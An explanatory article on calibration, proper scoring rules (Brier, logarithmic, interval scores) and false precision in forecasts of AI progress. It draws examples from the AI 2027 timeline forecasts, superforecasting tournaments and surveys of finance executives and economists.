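# Calibration and false precision in forecasts of AI progress

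## What a forecast states and how it is scored

A forecast of AI progress is a prediction, usually numerical, of what AI will be able to do, by when, and with what effect on the world. Researchers, AI companies, professional forecasters and market analysts make these forecasts as dates, probabilities, benchmark scores or sums of money. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. False precision is stating a forecast more exactly than its evidence supports.

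The methods for judging both come mostly from outside AI. Weather forecasters did much of the early work, since they make many forecasts and soon learn how each one turned out. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes how researchers in the 1970s developed the scoring of probability forecasts into a general method, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

### One forecast in four forms

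AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a supplement to a scenario about the automation of AI research, estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is roughly an AI system that programs better than a leading AI company's best engineers. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2026 to some time after 2050.

Reduced to a single number, that forecast is "2030", which is easy to quote but commits Lifland to very little. If the milestone arrives in 2033, the forecast was off by three years, but nobody can tell from the number whether Lifland would have found that surprising.

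The same view also implies about a 50% chance that a superhuman coder exists by mid-2030. This forecast gives a probability for a yes-or-no event that can be checked at a deadline, but it doesn't specify how the probability is spread before and after that date. Someone who is sure the milestone will come in either 2029 or 2031 could give the same 50% as someone who expects it next year or never.

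A range with quantiles gives more information. A quantile is the date before which a given share of the probability lies. Lifland's were 2026 for 10%, 2030 for 50% and after 2050 for 90%. One in five of a forecaster's 80% ranges should miss, with half of the misses at each end.

The fullest form of forecast is a distribution over dates, which gives a probability to every period and also to "never". The other forms can all be derived from it. People often confuse the mean, median and mode of a distribution, which can be far apart when it is lopsided. For example, a log-normal curve rises fast and trails off slowly. If it starts in April 2025, with a median wait of five years and a spread (σ) of 1.25, it comes close to Lifland's figures of 10% by April 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 90% by early 2050, though his own curve need not have this shape.

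| Summary | Meaning | Date on this curve | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | the peak, the single most likely moment | April 2026 | 11% |
| Median | half of the probability lies before it | April 2030 | 50% |
| Mean | the average of all dates, weighted by probability | early 2036 | 73% |

The small chances of very late dates make the mean a decade later than the mode. If the author gives any chance to "never", the mean does not exist.

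According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario has 2027 in its title because that was still the most likely year (the mode) in the forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median had already moved to 2028. In January 2026 the scenario's publisher, the AI Futures Project, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that press reports had compared the old mode with a new median. Some had compared it with the date a model gives when every input is set to its median, which can differ from the median of many simulated runs. Comparing medians, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive work moved from 2028 to December 2030. Measuring from the 2027 mode adds about a year to the apparent change.

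### Calibration, coverage, sharpness and discrimination

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a forecasting method calibrated if events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For ranges, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them, which should be about 80% for 80% ranges. Sharpness is how narrow the ranges are or, for yes-or-no questions, how far the probabilities are from an uninformative answer such as the base rate (how often events of that kind happen). Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Meteorologists call calibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution".

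*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. Anyone can therefore measure how sharp a forecast for 2035 is on the day it appears, but no one can measure its calibration until the outcome is known.

A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the general point that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative.

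Gneiting and colleagues ran a simulation in which, in each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number for the state of the weather and then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on that number. An ideal forecaster knew the state. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time, with ranges about 41% wider. Both passed the standard check, which tests whether outcomes land evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts, and so did two other forecasters with errors built in on purpose. The paper recommends preferring the sharpest of the calibrated forecasts, which has become a common rule in the field.

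US Weather Bureau records show the opposite combination, good discrimination with bad calibration. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecasters gave a probability below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. Rain was more frequent in each higher probability range, but when they gave 80% or more it still rained only half the time. They could tell wet periods from dry ones but gave them the wrong probabilities. Bad calibration is a less serious fault than bad discrimination. The weather scientists Zhu and Ebert explain that a statistician can always correct calibration afterwards by replacing the forecast probabilities with the frequencies that followed them, but this cannot add discrimination.

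### Scoring a probability

The Brier score folds all of this into one number. For yes-or-no questions it is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier added the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2. Both versions are still used, so a reader has to know which one an author uses before comparing two scores. His example has ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42 and saying 20% every time 0.44. On the now common scale from 0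 to 1, these scores are 0.095, 0.21 and 0.22.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Reversing the sign makes lower scores better, as with the Brier score. A forecaster then scores 0.69 for giving the actual outcome 50%, 4.6 for 1%, 6.9 for 0.1%, and infinity for 0%. The Brier score hardly separates 1% from 0.1% (0.980 against 0.998), so the choice of score determines how much that difference matters in forecasts of rare disasters.

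In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms by grouping forecasts with the same stated probability. The score equals a calibration term, minus a discrimination term, plus a base-rate term. The calibration term is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened. The discrimination term is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, f. The base-rate term is f(1 − f), which the forecaster cannot influence.

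Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Tom, estimate the probabilities of the same ten possible developments in AI, four of which happen. Ruth gives each one a 40% chance. Tom gives five of them a 95% chance, and three of those happen. He gives the other five a 5% chance, and one of those happens.

| | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Base-rate term | Brier score | Logarithmic score (lower is better) |
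|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Tom | 0.0725 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.2725 | 0.93 |
| Tom, relabelled 60% and 20% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

Tom can tell more likely events from less likely ones and Ruth cannot, but she beats him on both scores because he is far too confident. After relabelling, he wins on both. The relabelling gives him an unfair advantage because it uses the same outcomes on which he is then scored, and ten questions are too few to show that events he calls 95% likely happen 60% of the time.

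### Why honesty pays

If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where lower is better. The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals q, so her best strategy is to state her real belief. If she believes 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 from stating 70% and 0.30 from stating 100%. Scoring by the absolute difference between p and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) looks just as reasonable, but it rewards exaggeration, because she would then expect 0.42 from stating 70% and 0.30 from stating 100%.

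Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper. Brier described the practical consequence in 1950, writing that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with zeros and ones that his skill does not justify "is fooling nobody but himself".

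An improper rule can strongly reward overconfidence. Gneiting and Raftery compared 16,015 records of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest with forecasts, each based on five runs of a weather model from different starting conditions. The forecasts' errors were 1.55 times as large as the spread among the runs, so an honest forecaster ought to widen that spread. Four proper scores were best when the spread was multiplied by between 1.6 and 2.4. Two improper but intuitive scores were best when it was multiplied by 0.05 and 0.02, which would mean claiming near-certainty.

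Scores for forecasters of AI progress are directly comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions, because some questions are easier than others. "Skill scores", which express a score as an improvement on a reference forecast, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

### Scoring a date or a range

The continuous ranked probability score evaluates a full distribution over dates. For each date, the distribution gives a probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. The score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the milestone has arrived, 0 if not), integrated over all dates. It is measured in years, and for a single-date forecast it equals the size of the miss. A forecast of only "2030" can therefore be compared with a full distribution on the same scale.

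A score for ranges has to penalize width as well as misses, since otherwise an unlimited range would always score best. The interval score of Gneiting and Raftery adds the two penalties. For an 80% range, it is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range (twenty times for a 90% range). Nikola Jurkovic, another of the AI 2027 forecasters, published two 80% ranges for the superhuman coder in April 2025: 2025 to 2033 from a model that extrapolates the length of tasks AI can complete, and 2026 to 2040 after allowing for factors outside the models. If the milestone arrives in 2030, the penalty is 8 for the model's range and 14 for the wider one. If it arrives in 2036, the penalty is 8 + 30 = 38 for the model's range and 14 for the wider one. Lifland's range has no width to score because its upper end is "after 2050". The range ended at 2050 when first published,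 and the authors edited it four days later.

Ranges can have good coverage and a small average width and still be bad forecasts. In a simulation, Gneiting and Raftery compared three methods for making 95% ranges, and each method's ranges contained about 95% of 100,000 outcomes. The method with the narrowest ranges had an average width of 3.79, against 4.00 for the next narrowest, but it had a worse interval score because its ranges shrank to a single point just when the outcome was hardest to predict.

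### Bias and overprecision

Ranges can miss because they are biased, meaning centred in the wrong place, or because they are overprecise, meaning too narrow around their centre. If four of a forecaster's ten 80% ranges miss and all four outcomes land above the range, bias is the likelier fault, and the forecaster should move the ranges up. If two outcomes land above and two below, that suggests overprecision, and the forecaster should widen the ranges. Widening biased ranges also restores their coverage, but it makes them less sharp.

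*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three types of overconfidence found in psychology studies: overestimation (thinking one did better than one did), overplacement (wrongly thinking one did better than others) and overprecision (being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate). The first two often reverse, as people underestimate their own scores on easy tasks and place themselves below others on hard ones. Overprecision is more persistent. When people are asked for 90% ranges on questions such as the length of the Nile, their ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Some ways of asking reduce the problem, but none that the paper reviews makes the ranges too wide. The paper also points out that questions with two possible answers cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of one answer is both at once. To separate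 them, forecasters have to state ranges or whole distributions.

### Three forms of false precision

The simplest form of false precision is too many digits. Writing Lifland's date of 2030 as "May 2030" would add a month to a forecast whose 80% range spans more than twenty years. For probabilities, the question is how finely to divide the scale. Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, call the divisions bins. Whole percentages make 101 bins, the verbal scales of US intelligence agencies make seven, and "low, moderate, high confidence" makes three. The paper quotes Mark Lowenthal, who objects in an intelligence textbook that numbers may convey "a degree of precision that does not exist" and asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance.

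Rounding forecasts and checking whether their score gets worse tests whether the extra precision carries information. For a forecaster whose 63% is exactly right, rounding to 60% raises the expected Brier score by 0.03², or 0.0009. That difference is small, but Friedman and colleagues had 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to test, enough to detect a consistent loss from coarser scales.

A forecast range that is too narrow is overprecise, even if it contains no decimals. "2027 or 2028" can be far more falsely precise than "June 2031, give or take fifteen years". The test for overprecision is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within the stated ranges.

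The hardest form of false precision to see is uncertainty left out of the calculation. A model's distribution reflects only the uncertainties its builder put in, so it gives no weight to the chance that the model itself is wrong. The spread of the five weather runs was too small because they differed in their starting conditions and captured only some of the sources of error. Lifland's two models of April 2025 gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. His own forecast was 2030, partly because he gave some weight to the models being flawed or missing factors.

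The group's August 2026 forecast, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), shows the same step in probabilities. Its milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would sooner keep for coding than its human engineers. The model gave a 70% chance of reaching this milestone by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. One of the three forecasters thought this too confident and stated 60% and 80%, which roughly doubles the chance that the milestone comes after 2034. Such corrections can also move dates earlier. In January 2026, according to AI Futures Project, Lifland put the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model did. But Lifland put AI at the level of top human experts a year and a half earlier than the model did, because the model ignored the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. The forecasters used their own judgement to set the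 size of these corrections, since a model's output does not include the probability that the model itself is wrong.

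## How finely people can judge probabilities

One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters replaced a model's 70% with 60% based on personal judgement, and a colleague might as easily have chosen 65%. Whether the difference between 60% and 65% is informative depends on how finely people can judge probabilities. Researchers can measure this only where many people have forecast many events with known outcomes. The largest collections of such forecasts come from politics, where forecasters, like those who forecast AI, have few reliable models and rely mostly on judgement.

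### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting political forecasts in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. By 2003 they had made about 82,000 forecasts, some for several years ahead. A typical question offered three possible futures, such as more of something, less of it or about the same, and the expert gave each a probability.

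On average the experts did about as well as a rule that gives all three futures the same probability. They were somewhat better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but worse calibrated. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends will continue, beat them. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, note that such rules also beat human judgement in graduate admissions and in predicting parole violations. The experts who did best drew on many different ideas, while the worst tended to apply one grand theory to everything.

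According to Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock deliberately left out questions that already have well-established answers in the experts' fields. Experts would have scored better on those. The objection limits what the book shows about expertise in general, but it matters less for AI, where most of the questions people ask forecasters have no well-established answer.

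### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, held four forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for questions like those intelligence analysts face, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) puts the total at more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which relied on volunteers.

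To test its methods, the project randomly assigned some volunteers to an hour of online training in base rates, averaging several estimates, and common biases such as overconfidence. It also randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams that shared information online. The teams were more accurate than the individuals in all four years, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*.

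At the end of each year the researchers named the top 2% of performers "superforecasters" and put them in teams with each other. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70% kept that status from one year to the next, whereas most would have lost it if their scores had come from luck. The best of them in the second year scored 0.14 on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, where giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.53. Working in elite teams may account for some of the persistence.

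The project also pooled its volunteers' forecasts into one. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 70% is odds of 2.33 to 1. The formula takes the geometric mean of everybody's odds and raises it to a power, a, which the researchers estimated from earlier questions:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(a/n)

If three people each say 70% and the exponent a is 2, the pooled odds are 2.33² = 5.44, or a probability of 84%. The pooled forecast is more extreme than any of the three because people may have reached 70% using different evidence, in which case the group knows more than any one member. A value of a below 1 pulls the forecast towards 50%. The full version also gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records. Mellers and colleagues found it up to 60% more accurate than a simple average of forecasts from a control group.

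They also write that intelligent lay people using the project's methods were 30% more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Those methods include the pooling formula, so the comparison is better evidence of the whole system's strength than of any one volunteer's skill.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Friedman and colleagues used the project's records to answer Lowenthal's question about how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance. They analyzed 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions from the 1,832 people who had made at least 25 predictions in a tournament year.

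They scored the original forecasts with the Brier score, rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a wider bin, and scored the rounded forecasts. With three equal bins, for example, everything from 67% to 100% becomes 83.3%. Forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so they averaged the scores within each question and treated the 380 questions as their sample. If a question's average score rose from 0.160 to 0.200, they counted that as a 25% loss.

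The bins match the ways US intelligence reports express uncertainty. Phrases such as "we assess" imply only that something is more likely than not, which makes two bins. The researchers also tried the three confidence levels and two versions of the seven-term verbal scale. One version has equal bins, and the other, official since 2015, has narrow bins at the ends and wider ones between. Mellers's slides, *Returns to Precision*, give the official bounds as 1–5%, 5–20%, 20–45%, 45–55%, 55–80%, 80–95% and 95–99%.

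Each cell below gives the mean across questions, then the median. The last four columns show how much rounding worsened the Brier score.

| Group | Original Brier score | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | Seven bins (2015 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 / 0.121 | 31.4% / 22.1% | 11.8% / 7.3% | 1.9% / 1.2% | 0.7% / 0.9% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 / 0.162 | 15.0% / 9.9% | 5.9% / 3.6% | 0.5% / 0.2% | 0.5% / 0.6% |
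| Trained teams | 0.136 / 0.100 | 48.6% / 30.1% | 17.8% / 11.0% | 3.3% / 2.4% | 0.8% / 0.9% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 / 0.032 | 562.0% / 141.7% | 236.1% / 54.7% | 40.4% / 10.2% | 6.1% / 1.7% |

The means and medians for superforecasters are far apart because the losses are percentages of very small numbers. On half of the questions their average score was 0.032 or better, usually because they were nearly certain and right. Rounding that takes a question from 0.01 to 0.07 counts as a 600% loss, and a few such questions are enough to pull up the mean. The median is the better guide to an ordinary question. (The 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues prints 10.4% where the table has 40.4%. This looks like a misprint, since the journal article and the slides both have the higher figure.)

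For forecasters as a whole, rounding to seven bins makes scores only about 1% worse, but the loss is consistent. In *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a 2015 draft covering 288 of the questions, Friedman, Baker and colleagues found that the 2015 scale made scores worse on 72% of them. Coarser scales do much more damage. An ordinary group that says only "probably" or "probably not" loses about a fifth of its accuracy, and a very good group loses more than half.

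Rounding can also improve a score. Suppose a forecaster says 60% and 65% equally often, and an editor changes both to 62.5%. The change worsens her Brier score only if the events she gave 65% happen more than 2.5 percentage points more often than those she gave 60%, which is half the gap between her forecasts. If the difference is smaller than that, rounding improves her score.

### Why rounding hurts most near 0% and 100%

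For a calibrated forecaster, moving a probability by five percentage points raises the expected Brier score by 0.0025 anywhere on the scale. The score that she would have had without the change is much lower near the ends. A calibrated 59% has an expected score of 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.242, and a calibrated 2% has one of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Rounding to the bins in the study has these effects:

| Original forecast | Seven bins (2015 scale) | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
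|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 67.5%: score 3.0% worse | 64.3%: 1.2% worse | 50%: 3.3% worse | 75%: 11% worse |
| 2% | 3%: score 0.5% worse | 7.1%: 13.5% worse | 16.7%: 110% worse | 25%: 270% worse |

Seven equal bins move both forecasts by about five points, but the relative loss is more than ten times as large for the 2% forecast. It becomes 7.1%, which turns a 1-in-50 chance into 1 in 14, a difference that matters to anyone who has to act on the number. The 2015 scale nearly removes the loss at the ends but is coarser in the middle, where its bins are up to 25 points wide.

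The tournament data show the same pattern for superforecasters. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts to seven equal bins, superforecasters' median loss was 32.2% on forecasts below 14%, but only 1.0% on those between 43% and 56%. In the bin from 57% to 71%, which contains both 60% and 65%, the median loss was 4.1% for superforecasters and 2.2% for everyone. So differences within that bin carry some information, even for ordinary forecasters.

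Rounding everyone's most extreme forecasts, by contrast, improved the median score by 0.5%, and by 7.5% under the logarithmic score, which penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily. About 19% of all forecasts in the data were exactly 0% or 100%, and rounding moved these towards the middle, which reduced the penalty for overconfidence. Unlike superforecasters, ordinary forecasters were therefore falsely precise at the ends of the scale, where a difference of one or two points matters most.

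### Measuring a forecaster's precision

The simplest measure of granularity is how many different numbers a person uses. Mellers and colleagues counted an average of 22 different values per forecaster in the second year and 30 in each of the next two. In the rounding study, 49% of forecasts were multiples of ten, another 25% were other multiples of five, and the remaining quarter or so were figures like 63%.

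People can give forecasts in finer numbers than their judgment supports, so Friedman and colleagues estimated how many bins each forecaster needed. They rounded a person's forecasts into more and more bins, and stopped at the smallest number for which the median loss of accuracy from rounding was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average superforecaster needed 11.3 bins (standard deviation 5.6), each about nine percentage points wide. In the study's simplest regression, a man of average age and skill who was not a superforecaster needed about 3.6 bins.

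People with better Brier scores needed more bins, as did those who had received training or worked in a team. The project assigned training and teams at random, so training and teamwork probably caused some of the improvement. Once the researchers allowed for skill, education, numeracy and scores on reasoning tests made no detectable difference. The share of a person's forecasts that were not multiples of ten also made no detectable difference, so someone who writes 63% is no more likely to have judged finely than an equally skilled person who writes 60%.

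The researchers acknowledge that the number of bins a forecaster seems to need also depends on how many questions that person has answered. With more questions, smaller losses become statistically detectable, so the count goes up even if the person's judgement has not changed. The 11.3 bins are better read as a minimum the data could establish than as a limit of the human mind.

Writers on forecasting forums have proposed other measures, partly because equal steps in percentage points treat 94% and 99% as being as close as 60% and 65%. In odds, they are much further apart. The base-2 logarithm of the odds rises by one, or one "bit", each time the odds double:

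| Change in forecast | Odds | Difference in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 65% | 1.5 to 1.86 | 0.3 |
| 94% to 99% | 15.7 to 99 | 2.7 |

Rounding log odds to whole bits gives a scale of 50%, 67%, 80%, 89%, 94%, 97% and so on, with steps that shrink towards the ends. Both 60% and 65% become 67%, while 94% and 99% remain distinct. This fits the logarithmic score, which also magnifies differences near 0% and 100%.

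Every kind of rounding is unreliable in small samples. If a forecaster says 75% and the event happens, rounding up to 77% improves the score by luck, so the measured loss fluctuates as the bins get wider. Another method is to add random noise to each forecast's log-odds, score the altered forecasts, repeat this many times, and find the smallest amount of noise that makes the average score noticeably worse. Under the logarithmic score, noise that is equally likely to push a forecast up or down always worsens the expected score, so the loss rises smoothly as the noise increases. This can fail under the Brier score, because noise can improve the expected score of a forecast that was confident and wrong.

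All of these methods require someone to decide how large a loss counts as noticeable, and they can be applied only to a collection of forecasts. If a card player who has counted the deck and someone answering on a whim both say 32.7% for the same draw, they get the same score, even though only the card player can justify the number.

### Rounding to the nearest five points

The popular book *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that superforecasters lost accuracy even when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest five percentage points. Forum writers have disputed this. The research paper from the same year, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, tested rounding to the nearest 5, 10 and 33 points. It reports a significant loss of accuracy for superforecasters at 10 points but not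 at 5, and for the other groups only at 33. The later estimate of 11.3 bins agrees with the paper's result, since a scale in steps of ten has 11 values and one in steps of five has 21.

A loss that is too small to detect may still exist. If a calibrated forecaster's numbers fall evenly across a bin of width w, rounding them to the midpoint adds w²/12 to the expected Brier score. Compared with the superforecasters' mean score of 0.093, the losses are:

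| Rounding to the nearest | Added to Brier score | Share of 0.093 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.0008 | 0.9% |
| 5 points | 0.0002 | 0.2% |
| 1 point | 0.000008 | 0.01% |

For a forecaster with that average score and 150 independent questions, the measured effect of five-point rounding would vary by about 0.0007 in either direction through chance alone, more than three times the loss from rounding. The loss would reach twice the random variation only with roughly 7,000 questions. No one in the tournaments answered close to that many, so a non-significant result at five points was likely whether or not the extra precision was real.

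The evidence suggests that a superforecaster's 60% and 70% mean different things, and that 60% and 65% probably do too, but nobody has shown a difference between 63% and 64%. In the middle of the scale, rounding to the nearest five percentage points changes scores so little that it hardly matters whether the finer distinctions are real. Near 0% and 100%, rounding can matter a great deal. For example, it turns 2% into 0%, for which the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty if the event happens.

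### How far the result reaches

IARPA had its tournament questions written precisely enough for judges to record the outcomes later, but many real forecasts don't meet that standard. The 2015 draft cites a sample of 2,897 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, a third of which were too vague to score. A forecaster who is precise on tournament questions may not be as precise when it is unclear what the question means as well as what will happen.

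The study also compared numbers with the same numbers after rounding, not people who used numbers with people who used words. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. People who had to give numerical probabilities were more overconfident, especially those who were bad at the task. Those who received numerical estimates from others were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information first. Although rounding a good forecaster's numbers loses information, requiring numbers from a poor forecaster can add error that a vaguer answer would have avoided.

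Skill in one field may not carry over to another. The superforecasters earned their title mostly on geopolitical and economic questions, and they later did badly on several questions about AI. To find people with comparable skill in a new field, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organizers who have the resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. Organizers could do this with questions about next year's benchmark scores, but questions about milestones in the 2030s would not resolve until then.

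The rounding study's short time horizons are its most serious limit. Its forecasts were made an average of 76 days before their questions closed, with a standard deviation of 80 days. Friedman and colleagues checked that easy late forecasts had not produced their result. They set aside 109,240 "lay-ups", forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% from a question's last two weeks, and split the rest by horizon into three equal groups. The losses from rounding were broadly similar in each group. But even the longest horizons were short compared with AI timelines, and the researchers say their data cannot describe forecasts made several years ahead.

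In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner write that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's older study, *Expert Political Judgment*, declined towards chance at about five years. When forecasters can barely tell likely events from unlikely ones, a five-point difference between two of their forecasts carries little information. The tournament results therefore support stating a skilled forecaster's probability to the nearest five points for an AI benchmark a few months away, but not choosing between 60% and 65% for an automated coder by January 2030, more than three years ahead.

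## The record of market research firms and financial forecasters

Most business forecasts about AI are of quantities, such as the size of a market in 2030 or next year's spending on data centres. Unlike a 60% chance of an event, a single figure such as "$700 billion" expresses no uncertainty unless the forecaster adds a range. How often these ranges contain the actual outcome is easiest to measure in finance, where the same people forecast the same quantities every quarter and often learn the answer within a year or two.

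### Finance chiefs and the stock market

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) uses a survey that Duke University sends to 2,000 to 3,000 senior finance executives each quarter. Most respondents are chief financial officers. Between June 2001 and March 2011, respondents made 13,346 forecasts of the coming year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. Each gave an expected return and an 80% range, with a 1-in-10 chance that the actual return would fall below the range and a 1-in-10 chance that it would fall above.

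The actual return fell inside the executives' range only 36.3% of the time. Even in the calmest quarters of the decade, the share reached only 59%. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range wider than that.

The narrowness of the ranges can by itself account for nearly all the misses. If returns follow a bell curve with the historical spread, a range of 14.5 points centered on the middle of that curve would contain about 34% of outcomes, close to the 36.3% that the researchers observed. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same conclusion from 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. The executives' expected returns had no systematic bias, but their ranges were far too narrow.

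The interval score penalizes a range both for being wide and for missing the outcome. On the same bell curve, the average penalty is about 86 for the 14.5-point range and 58 for the 42.2-point range, so the wider range is a much better forecast even though it looks less expert.

An executive who knew a lot about the coming year could justify a narrower range than history suggests, but outcomes would then have fallen inside that range about as often as the executive expected. A stronger objection to the finding of overprecision is that only 5% to 8% of the people surveyed responded in a typical quarter, and those who didn't may have been less sure of themselves. A separate study of Japanese chief executives, using 50 years of survey data, found similar overprecision, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to the American respondents.

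When markets were turbulent, the executives lowered the bottom of their ranges, but by too little, and their ranges contained the actual return least often in those periods. After a return fell outside an executive's range, the next range was usually wider, but the overprecision persisted. The executives' ten-year ranges were also too narrow, though by less.

Executives who gave narrow forecast ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects. Their companies tended to invest more and carry more debt, although Ben-David and colleagues could not establish that overprecision was the cause. Companies rely on similar internal forecasts when they decide how much to spend on AI.

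### Professional economists

Unlike finance chiefs, who forecast the stock market as a sideline, the people who answer the Survey of Professional Forecasters forecast the economy for a living. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the survey every quarter and asks them to assign probabilities, adding up to 100%, to ranges of an outcome such as economic growth or inflation. In May 2024, for example, they gave an average probability of 40% to core inflation being between 2.5% and 2.9% that year.

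*Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, by Campbell and Moore, covers 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the economists were on average 53% confident and were right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. Some economists guessed too high and others too low, so a shared bias doesn't explain the gap. The more experienced ones were right more often, but they were also more confident, so the gap between their confidence and their accuracy was no smaller.

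The forecasters' mistake was to be 53% confident on average when they were right only 23% of the time. The low accuracy is not a failure in itself, since nobody can pick the correct narrow range every time. If every forecast had been exactly 53%, the average Brier score would have been 0.27, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A forecaster who always said 23% would have scored 0.18.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York tested the same survey's forecasts of output growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022, as described in Marco Del Negro's *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024). For each forecast, they divided the squared error by the variance implied by the forecaster's own probabilities. This ratio should average 1 if forecasters are well calibrated. It was between 2 and 4 for forecasts one to two years ahead, and below 1 for forecasts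 less than a year ahead.

If errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of 2 means that an 80% range would contain about 64% of outcomes, and a ratio of 4 means about 48%. So the economists were, if anything, slightly too cautious about the next few quarters and much too confident about the year after. The evidence of overconfidence is firm only for output growth more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, the uncertainty range for the ratio always included 1. The pattern remains when the pandemic is left out, but its size depends on the period and on how the survey's ranges are converted into a smooth distribution.

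This result is milder than Campbell and Moore's, partly because the two measures differ. Campbell and Moore's figures compare confidence in a range with how often the outcome fell within it. Variance also depends on the small probabilities given to distant outcomes, so a forecaster can put far too much probability on one favourite range and still have a large enough variance.

The survey's respondents also differed greatly in how certain they were. For next year's output growth, the most certain economists gave forecasts with a standard deviation below one percentage point in most years (an 80% range less than 2.6 points wide), while the least certain often gave ones above two (an 80% range more than 5 points wide). Average uncertainty about output doubled when the pandemic began in 2020. Average uncertainty about inflation hardly rose between 2020 and 2022, even though most forecasters sharply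 raised their inflation forecasts.

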